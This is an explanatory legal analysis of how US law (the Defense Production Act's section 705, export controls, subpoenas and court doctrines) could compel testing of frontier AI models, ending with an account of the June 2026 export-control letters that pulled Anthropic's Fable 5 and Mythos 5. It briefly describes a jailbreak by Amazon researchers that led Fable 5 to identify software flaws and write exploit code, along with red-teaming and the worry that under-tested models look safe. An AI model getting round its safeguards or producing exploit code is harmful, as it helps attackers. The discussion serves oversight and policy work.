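# Legal authorities governments can use to compel AI model testing

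## What would it mean to compel an AI model test, and where can the power come from?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to models no more than a year behind the state of the art. A developer trains such a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the output is good enough to use. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, including by training it not to refuse requests. Customers of the leading companies rarely get a copy. They send requests to the developer's servers through a website or programming interface, and the developer can filter both the requests and the responses.

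An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Anthropic's Mythos model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours (Ball and Frazier, 2026, *Kicking the Tires*). Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

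Leading developers already let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models by agreement, but a company can decline. To compel a test, a government needs either a law under which a court will order the company to comply or a way to deny the company something it wants if it refuses.

### Six things a government might demand

"Compelling a test" can mean at least six different things, and a law that plainly covers one of them may be useless for another.

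The smallest demand is for existing records, such as test reports, logs and internal messages about the results. These show what the developer already knew, which public information often doesn't. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. But records cover only the tests the company chose to run.

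A government can fill the gaps by ordering the developer to run new tests. Officials choose the question, such as whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, and the developer has to find out. But the developer's staff still do the testing, and if they make only a half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous ability, the reported results look much like those of a safe model.

If the government can use the model through an interface, its own testers can ask the questions, repeat the company's experiments and follow up on odd results. But they see only the finished product, including its filters. If the model refuses to write an attack program, they learn that the safeguards held in that test, but not whether the model could write the program without the safeguards.

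That requires an unsafeguarded version, with the filters off and the trained refusals removed or reduced. Access to an unreleased version lets testers examine the model before its public release. It may also be the only way to examine a model that the company uses only in-house, where it can still do harm.

Testers who have a model's weights can run it on their own machines without the company watching, inspect its internal workings, and retrain it to see what a thief could make it do. Holding the weights also makes the testers another target for theft. Some of this work may not require a copy to leave the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

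Delaying a release allows time for the other demands but gives an evaluator no information by itself. Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary version, a test period two or three weeks before general release. Without some pause, testers may describe a dangerous capability that the public can already use.

The higher items on the list don't always include the lower ones. Access to the weights doesn't show how well the company guards its own copy, or who overruled whom before a launch. Records and interviews are better for that. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at level one. They think levels three and four are not yet feasible, and only level four would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. So even a legal right to everything on the list would leave some doubt.

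### The forms a demand can take

A regulation binds every company that fits its description, whereas a subpoena is an order to one recipient. The Department of Agriculture's rule under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct, fund and survey industry for national defence, defines the subpoena and two related orders. An administrative subpoena calls a witness to testify and may also require documents and "physical objects or property". A demand for information requires the recipient to provide facts. An inspection authorisation requires the recipient to let officials conduct an inspection. Agencies don't have such powers by default. A Department of Justice report to Congress describes subpoena power as granted by Congress and limited by statute.

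Other instruments offer a company something in exchange for accepting conditions. A licence permits an activity the government otherwise forbids, such as exporting a technology, a contract pays the company, and a settlement ends an investigation or a lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has settled most of its data-security cases, with security duties and outside audits among the terms. A company can turn down any of these bargains if it can do without the permission or the money, or would rather fight the case, whereas the recipient of a subpoena can only comply or challenge it.

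### Why a presidential order is not enough

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, hours before a nationwide strike was due to begin. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black wrote for the majority that a President's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself".

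The government's lawyers did not claim to have a statute. Two statutes did allow seizures on certain conditions, and one of them was the DPA, but the lawyers admitted that the President had not met the conditions and called the DPA's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. They argued from the sum of the President's constitutional powers, including command of the armed forces. The majority answered that taking private property to keep labour disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers, and that Congress had considered seizure for that purpose in 1947 and turned it down. (Congress has since let the DPA's seizure provisions lapse.)

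The same rule applies to an executive order on AI testing. The President cannot create a duty for a private company just by signing an order, but can use one to tell agencies how to exercise powers that Congress has already given them, or what to put in their contracts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 so relied on the DPA. Justice Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case, which Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* summarises, is now the usual way to sort these disputes. He thought presidential power was strongest where Congress has authorised the act and weakest where Congress has opposed it, with a "zone of twilight" where Congress has done neither. An order to hand over a model, with no statute behind it, would fall in that zone at best.

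### How judges read the statutes

The argument then turns to what Congress wrote, often decades before frontier models existed. For forty years, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as Chevron deference. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but judges decide the limits of that discretion. An agency's expertise still carries some weight on factual questions, so a judge may well listen to the Commerce Department on whether a model could help with a cyberattack. But whether "information" in a 1950 statute includes the results of a test that nobody has run yet is a legal question, and the department's answer does not bind the judge.

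Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute, to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court has used this kind of reasoning to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules, and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people under a workplace-safety law.

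The U.S. Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine again in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the President "regulate" importation, among other things, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Court held, six to three, that this power does not include tariffs. Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, noting that the Court had already rejected nearly the same argument in the student-debt case. They also refused to make one for foreign affairs, at least where tariffs are concerned. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case.

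How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. Tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone. A request for a few companies' test records is not a tax, and it would be hard to call it a decision of vast significance. The doctrine is a bigger obstacle to a rule that no frontier model may go on sale without federal approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the doctrine, along with other parts of administrative law, means Congress would have to pass a new statute before such a rule could be imposed. Mark and Scher consider such approval sound policy, so they had no reason to want this conclusion.

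The Institute for Law & AI had suggested that a President might use IEEPA to make US developers undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The tariff ruling doesn't rule this out. The statute lets the President "investigate", "compel" and "prohibit", and act through licences, and the justices declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports. But IEEPA covers only dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and Congress exempted "information" and "informational materials", which may or may not include model weights. Ball and Frazier dismiss the statute as a basis for a government review of US companies' models. That seems right for releases inside the United States, but the case for applying it to sales abroad is at least arguable.

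### Procedure, and the limits of a demand for information

An agency with statutory authority must still follow procedure. To make a binding rule, it normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains its final version. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, it must then wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, unless it finds good cause not to. Mark and Scher worry that this process is too slow for AI. Some instruments need no new rule. An agency can issue a subpoena if it already has that power, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send an is-informed letter telling one company that it needs a licence for specified exports.

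The same title of the U.S. Code bars agencies from requiring a report or an inspection unless the law authorises it. If the recipient of a subpoena contests it, a judge decides whether it is lawful. If it is, the judge orders compliance, and a recipient that still refuses can be punished for contempt.

The leading case on how far such demands can go is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). In 1947 the FTC ordered salt producers to file detailed reports showing that they were still obeying an earlier order about pricing. Two of them refused, calling the order a fishing expedition because the Commission had not accused them of any new violation. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Commission. It held that a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency's motive can be mere "official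 curiosity". Companies are also supposed to ask the agency to narrow an excessive demand before going to court, which the two salt producers had not done.

This legal test favors the government. Firms rarely challenge investigative demands in court and usually lose when they do, according to the law-journal article *Agency Power to Investigate*. A developer would have few legal grounds for withholding existing safety records from an agency with authority over its business.

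Demands for the model itself are harder to defend. One of the salt companies warned that if the Commission won, it could next make car makers file automobiles along with their reports. Justice Jackson, writing for the Court, replied that the limits on the power would stop the Commission "considerably short" of that. Using a power to require "reports" to make a developer hand over model weights looks a lot like making a car maker file an automobile. A power to inspect, or to require physical objects or property, gives the government a better argument, though a judge would still have to decide whether that power covers weights. Demands for new tests fall between demands for existing information and demands for the model. The salt companies only had to compile prices and terms of sale from their own business. A judge might well see weeks of new experiments as something other than a report, and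 *Morton Salt* does not settle the point.

The salt and tariff cases also differ on how much novelty matters. The FTC had never used its reporting power in this way before 1947, but the justices held that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. In *Learning Resources*, all six justices in the majority treated the fact that no President had ever found a tariff power in IEEPA as strong evidence that there was none. The wording of the statutes probably explains the difference. Congress had expressly empowered the FTC to require special reports, but it had never mentioned tariffs in IEEPA. An agency that wants AI test results under an old statute has a much stronger case if the statute expressly authorizes something close to that demand.

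### The 2024 starting point

In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI reviewed eleven groups of existing US powers, from the DPA to the rules on dangerous pathogens, and asked whether together they could provide full oversight of frontier AI. It defined full oversight as tracking and licensing hardware, tracking and licensing the creation of models, and licensing their spread. Its short answer was "no", even though it had deliberately included powers that officials were unlikely to use and some that would face serious legal challenges. It did not estimate the odds in any particular lawsuit, because too much would depend on how an agency used the power.

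Later writers with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. Mark and Scher want the government to approve models before release, and Ball and Frazier prefer a voluntary system, but both pairs doubt that current law supports a mandatory one. Ball and Frazier go further and argue that even compelling the disclosure of a single model doesn't fit neatly under any of the DPA's powers.

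Full oversight is a very demanding standard, however, and a government that cannot license every frontier model may still be able to read a developer's test logs. The Institute for Law & AI ranked its eleven groups by likely usefulness and put the DPA first, partly because the Commerce Department was already using it to collect information from developers.

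## Can the Defense Production Act require developers to report red-team results?

Section 705 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950), which lets the government gather information, probably allows it to obtain red-team results that a developer already has. It is much less certain whether the government can also use section 705 to order new tests. The Commerce Department based its demands on AI developers on this section, but the one attempt to write an AI reporting rule under it stopped at the proposal stage. Section 705 is separate from Title I, which lets the President put government contracts ahead of other work and which the Pentagon threatened to use against a developer in 2026.

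### How section 705 works

Congress gave the power to the President, who can delegate it. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated it to the Commerce Department, among others, and BIS exercises it within Commerce. The government can require information from "any person", which includes companies. It doesn't need a contract with the developer or any suspicion that the developer has broken the law.

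The President may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can obtain information, require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books, premises or property, and take sworn testimony. For red-teaming, BIS could ask for the test report, question under oath the employee who ran the test, and tell the company to keep detailed logs of its later tests.

The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act, but Congress left that judgement to the President. The power includes studies of how well US industry can support the national defence. Congress defined national defence broadly to cover military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. Homeland security in turn includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks.

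Before the government sends a demand, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer that had let CAISI test its model might argue that BIS should ask CAISI first. That argument would fail if BIS wanted something CAISI lacked, such as the company's internal results.

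If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to testify or produce documents. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term is a more serious threat, at least to the executives who decide to refuse.

Other provisions give companies less reason to refuse. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish its information unless the government determines that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The rule's drawback is that the public would normally not see the red-team results. The Act also protects a company from damages for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer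 that handed over a contractor's red-team report would therefore have a good defence if the contractor sued over a nondisclosure agreement.

### The surveys BIS already runs

BIS mostly uses section 705 to survey industries that the military depends on. On 16 November 2026 it began a survey of additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), about 500 firms will have to describe their capital spending, machine use, powder supplies and software. The two departments want to know why approving printed parts for military use is so slow and expensive. They will use the combined answers to set purchasing policy and choose investments. Individual answers stay confidential and are exempt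 from freedom-of-information requests.

Such surveys are routine. In a 2025 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that 28,000 businesses would spend 308,000 hours a year answering them, or about 11 hours each. Most include questions on employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, according to another BIS notice. AI companies have had little experience with them. As of 2024, BIS had last assessed the US AI industry in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

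Questions about red-teaming would be new to these surveys, but perhaps not a large departure. The 3D-printing survey is largely about how firms test and certify their products, and a survey of how AI developers test their models could have a similar aim.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 rule

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information "on an ongoing basis" from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so. These are, roughly, large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The companies were to report how they trained the models and kept the training secure, who owned and held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-teaming. The order cited the Defense Production Act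 without naming a section. The Institute for Law & AI identified section 705 as the relevant authority, based on the order's wording and the department's later statements.

The Commerce Department had started requiring companies to report their safety test results by 29 January 2024. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the department's agencies, still had to write. The department announced the requirement on social media with few details, and months later the Institute for Law & AI could find no public notice setting out what companies had to file.

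BIS proposed a permanent version in September 2024, as an amendment to its survey regulations. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would require a company to notify BIS every quarter if it trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. BIS would then ask about the same subjects as the executive order, including the results of structured testing and the ownership and possession of the weights, according to the law firm summary *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (Skadden, 2024). BIS did not ask for a copy of the weights.

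In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it needed the information to make sure these models were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries or others to misuse. Some supporters of the rule doubted that the reports would tell officials enough. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), a submission for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, urged BIS to widen the quarterly reports to give a more valid picture of red-team results. Chaudhry also wanted a confidential channel through which employees could contact the government. This would help because officials have little chance of noticing what a company leaves out of a report about itself.

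The rule had not become final by November 2024, the date of the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule is not binding. It is also unclear whether any developer filed a report in the year or so that the demands were in force.

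The revocation cancelled an instruction to the Commerce Department but did not change section 705, so any President could give the same instruction again. BIS could also act fairly quickly, because rules under the Act are exempt from the usual federal rule-making procedure. An agency must still take public comments for at least 30 days, but in urgent circumstances it can issue a temporary rule first and take the comments afterwards.

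### What the thresholds would catch

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A cluster exactly at the BIS threshold, running at full speed, would reach the training threshold in about 11.6 days (10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds). In practice, chips are idle much of the time because they need data or results from other chips. If the cluster ran at 40% of its theoretical speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, it would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

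At that rate the cluster could complete three such runs in one quarter. A developer could start a run after one quarterly report, finish it and release the model before the next report was due. The executive order also covered companies that only intended to develop such a model, which would have helped because officials could have learned of a run before it started.

A more serious problem emerged in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. The 2024 threshold would not have covered these models. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high, so officials relying on public estimates might not have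 realised this. The cluster threshold might still have covered the company, although a developer that rents its computers could argue that the cluster belongs to the cloud provider.

BIS could change the thresholds without going to Congress, because they came from the executive order and the proposed rule, and Section 705 sets none. A new rule could use a lower threshold or one based on what a model can do. BIS could also send a survey to a list of named developers, much as it is doing with the 500 firms in its 3D-printing survey.

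### The objections

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned the legality of section 4.2, but no court ruled on the question before the section was revoked.

One objection was that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI considered this objection legally dubious. It also seems weak against a reporting requirement, because a company that has to report its test results can still build and sell whatever it likes.

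*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, makes a more careful version of the argument. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but argues that the information must still serve the Act's purpose, which is to secure goods and services for the national defence. In Mehra's reading, AI is not in short supply, the order was about general social harms such as bias and job losses, and the reports looked like preparation for future regulation. Mehra borrows the test that a presidential order needs a clear "nexus" with the purposes of the law it relies on from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court decision about a different statute.

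The test is sensible, but section 4.2 satisfies it better than Mehra allows. The passages about bias and lost jobs come from the opening parts of the order. Section 4.2's own stated purpose was to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for the national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. The military buys AI models and has good reason to ask whether an adversary could manipulate them. Evidence that a model can help someone attack a power grid also bears on protecting critical infrastructure, which Congress expressly included in its definition of national defence. BIS would find it much harder to justify demanding tests for bias in hiring software.

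Mehra objects mostly to the reasons Biden gave. The brief's list of lawful uses includes requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defence networks or critical infrastructure, which is much more intrusive than asking for a report.

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) also criticises the Act's definition of national defence, calling it "ever-expanding" and arguing that it has turned the Act into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. This is a fair criticism of policy, but it wouldn't help a developer much in court, because Congress did much of the expanding itself. It added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001.

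The claim that the President needed an emergency to use section 705 is weaker. The section contains no such condition, and in the Act's opening policy statement Congress told agencies responsible for defence purchasing to assess industry under "both peacetime and emergency conditions". The critics' best historical evidence is a 1992 complaint by President George H. W. Bush that collecting industrial data this way in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". The remark has no legal force, and BIS has continued to run peacetime surveys.

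The Institute for Law & AI was more troubled by the order's demand for continuous reporting, because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. The wording of the Act again favours the government. Section 705 covers "reports" and record-keeping without limiting them to a single occasion, and the policy statement calls for agencies to "continuously assess" industry. A company would have a stronger argument under the requirement that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand. A fixed list of questions about red-teaming, repeated every quarter, would easily meet that requirement, but an open-ended duty to answer any future question from BIS might not.

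Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, citing the cost of compliance, possible delays to products and the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. The brief does not estimate the cost in dollars, and reports from a few developers would probably add little to the 308,000 hours a year that businesses already spend on BIS surveys. Mehra suggests that judges would defer more if a President presented the reports as a defence against foreign adversaries. That advice is less safe now that three justices have declined to make such an exception to the doctrine in the tariff case.

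A developer could separately object that a compulsory report is compelled speech under the First Amendment.

### Existing results and new tests

The government has a strong case for requiring developers to report results that already exist. Officials can demand a red-team report as a record and its findings as information. They can also question the people who produced them about how hard they tried and what they left out. Section 705 offers some protection for records that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a test log with details of how to make a pathogen. The company need not send its original records away if it supplies a certified copy or agrees with the government on a statement of what the records contain.

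Section 705 does not mention testing. It lets the government obtain information, require reports, make inspections and take testimony, and a court enforcing a subpoena can order only testimony and documents. The government's best reply is probably that answering a survey always takes some new work. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells recipients of one survey that it understands their forecasts are speculative, so it sometimes asks for answers that are not in a company's files. But a manager can write a forecast in an afternoon, whereas testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen may take weeks and require outside specialists.

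Executive Order 14110 came close to ordering new tests. Until NIST issued its guidance on red-teaming, the order required companies to report the results of tests that a company "has conducted" on certain dangers, including biological weapons and software attacks, so a company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. After that, companies were to report how their models performed in testing based on the guidance. Officials could have read this as requiring developers who had never done such testing to start. Because the order was revoked, no judge had to decide whether section 705 authorized such a requirement.

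BIS could avoid most of the legal risk by asking which tests from a standard list a developer has run, when it ran them and what it found. A developer that hasn't run a test would have to say so. The government still wouldn't have that result, but few companies would want to admit, in a report that a later investigator might obtain, that they released a model without checking whether it could help make a weapon.

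Officials might also be able to use the inspection power to visit the company and test the model themselves. That depends on whether "property" includes a model and whether "inspection" includes running it. Neither term is in the Act's list of definitions.

### An Act with an expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. The temporary provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and were next due to expire on 30 September 2026. A draft stopgap funding law moved that date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House passed the Senate-approved bill by 370 votes to 48 (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, 2026). The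 law was in force by early November, when DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) described efforts to save a cybersecurity law that expires the same day. No further extension had surfaced by 5 December.

Another lapse would not necessarily end the power to demand information. Section 705 gives the President that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would mean until December 2028. A developer could argue that section 705 expires with the rest of the Act, because it is not among the few provisions, such as the review of foreign takeovers, that Neenan and Nicastro (2023) list as permanent in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. A developer could also ask what "administration" of the Act remains once the rest of it has expired. The government would answer that the two extra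 years mean nothing if section 705 ends with everything else, and judges generally try not to read a statute in a way that leaves some of its words without effect. Congress could also close the gap retroactively, as it did after the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, when it backdated the renewal to the day the Act had expired.

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the Act for longer, until 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. It would raise the maximum fines for refusing a section 705 demand and for disclosing confidential information from $10,000 to $100,000 each, though even the higher amount is small for a company with billions in revenue. The bill would also restrict the use of section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information. That would hardly affect red-team reports, but it could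 complicate a demand for records of real users' conversations with a model. The Senate had no companion bill as of August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The bill would not require AI testing, but it would set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, within the committee that coordinates use of the Act. Its most useful change for AI testing may be adding public health emergencies to the definition of national defence. BIS could then cite epidemic preparedness as its reason for asking whether a model helps people make dangerous pathogens, without having to tie the question to terrorism or the military.

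## Can export controls make testing a condition of releasing a model?

BIS can probably require tests before a developer sends a model's weights abroad or shares them with foreign staff. Its power is much less certain when foreign customers only use the model over the internet, which is how the leading companies usually sell access. The Commerce Department claimed that power in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days. CAISI tested the safeguards before the department fully relented, but no known letter made that decision depend on the results. No judge ruled on whether the department had acted lawfully.

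### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the regulations list more than 3,000 items that exporters need a licence to send abroad or to certain countries. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use a product, so BIS can control a data file as well as a machine.

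Sending a controlled item out of the country is an export, and so is uploading it to a foreign server. If a company in California gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the regulations treat that as an export to Canada, called a "deemed export," even though nothing crosses a border. The deemed export rule doesn't cover sharing with US citizens or lawful permanent residents, who are not "foreign persons" under the rule, or sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

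Published software and data generally fall outside the regulations. Either counts as published if the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", so BIS cannot normally control open-source software.

Other controls depend on who will use an item and for what, and can apply to products that are not on the list. BIS can impose one on a single company through an unpublished is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often ahead of a public rule.

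A company has few ways to challenge export controls in court. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments, and from the federal law normally used to ask a judge to overturn an agency decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its statute, but those cases are harder to win. Disobeying during the case is dangerous because a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than for defying a section 705 demand.

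### Testing as a condition of chip exports

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already makes independent testing a condition of some chip exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, covers sales to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licence applications for these sales, but it now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. One condition is that a third-party laboratory checks every shipment before it leaves the United States, although it may test a representative sample of the chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in any party to the deal.

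The laboratory confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth and other specifications match the licence application. This check keeps an exporter from shipping a more powerful chip than BIS approved, but it does not require anyone to test an AI model. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains, the conditions also include a certification that model weights trained on the chips will not go to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

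BIS could use the same method for a frontier model's weights. It could refuse a licence by default unless an independent laboratory has tested the model, and ask for the developer's existing test records as part of the application. ECRA gives it a fairly good legal basis for this. The last item in the Act's list of powers allows any other action needed to carry out the Act, unless the law prohibits it, and BIS cited that list as authority for the chip rule.

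Deciding what counts as a pass would be harder. Chip controls can set a limit on memory bandwidth, but there is no agreed limit for how easily a user may get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic proposed a scoring system for such bypasses, known as jailbreaks, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easy the method is to find. BIS could base a licence condition on a system like this, but it had no such system in June 2026.

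### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold BIS had proposed for its reporting rule. The rule did not cover published weights or, according to the law firm analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026), a customer's use of a model.

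In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the outcome as a policy of non-enforcement, and it is unclear whether the department ever formally deleted the rule. Either way, BIS was not enforcing any control on model weights a year later, when it became worried about Anthropic's models and turned to an is-informed letter.

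### The letters of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to block hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

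Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes two very different accounts of what happened. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic called the problem a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

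On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model. The order, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), covered exports to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience and did not explain what specific danger the department had found.

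The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide.

Anthropic's engineers then met or spoke with officials almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

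Lutnick withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. The third letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity. In the letter's last paragraph, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government, quotes that paragraph in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

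### What CAISI tested, and whether relief depended on it

Anthropic gives the clearest public account of the testing. After the 12 June letter, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

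If that is an accurate summary of CAISI's view, the Commerce Department's own testers apparently thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick ordered the models off the market, which is awkward for the department. But "extraordinarily strong" is Anthropic's report of the finding, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in how it sounded. Anthropic did not say how long CAISI tested, what methods it used or whether it tested the old safeguards before or after the letter.

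The department's explanations barely mention testing. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners (first reported by Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). When he withdrew the controls, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, the risk that they would end up with the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

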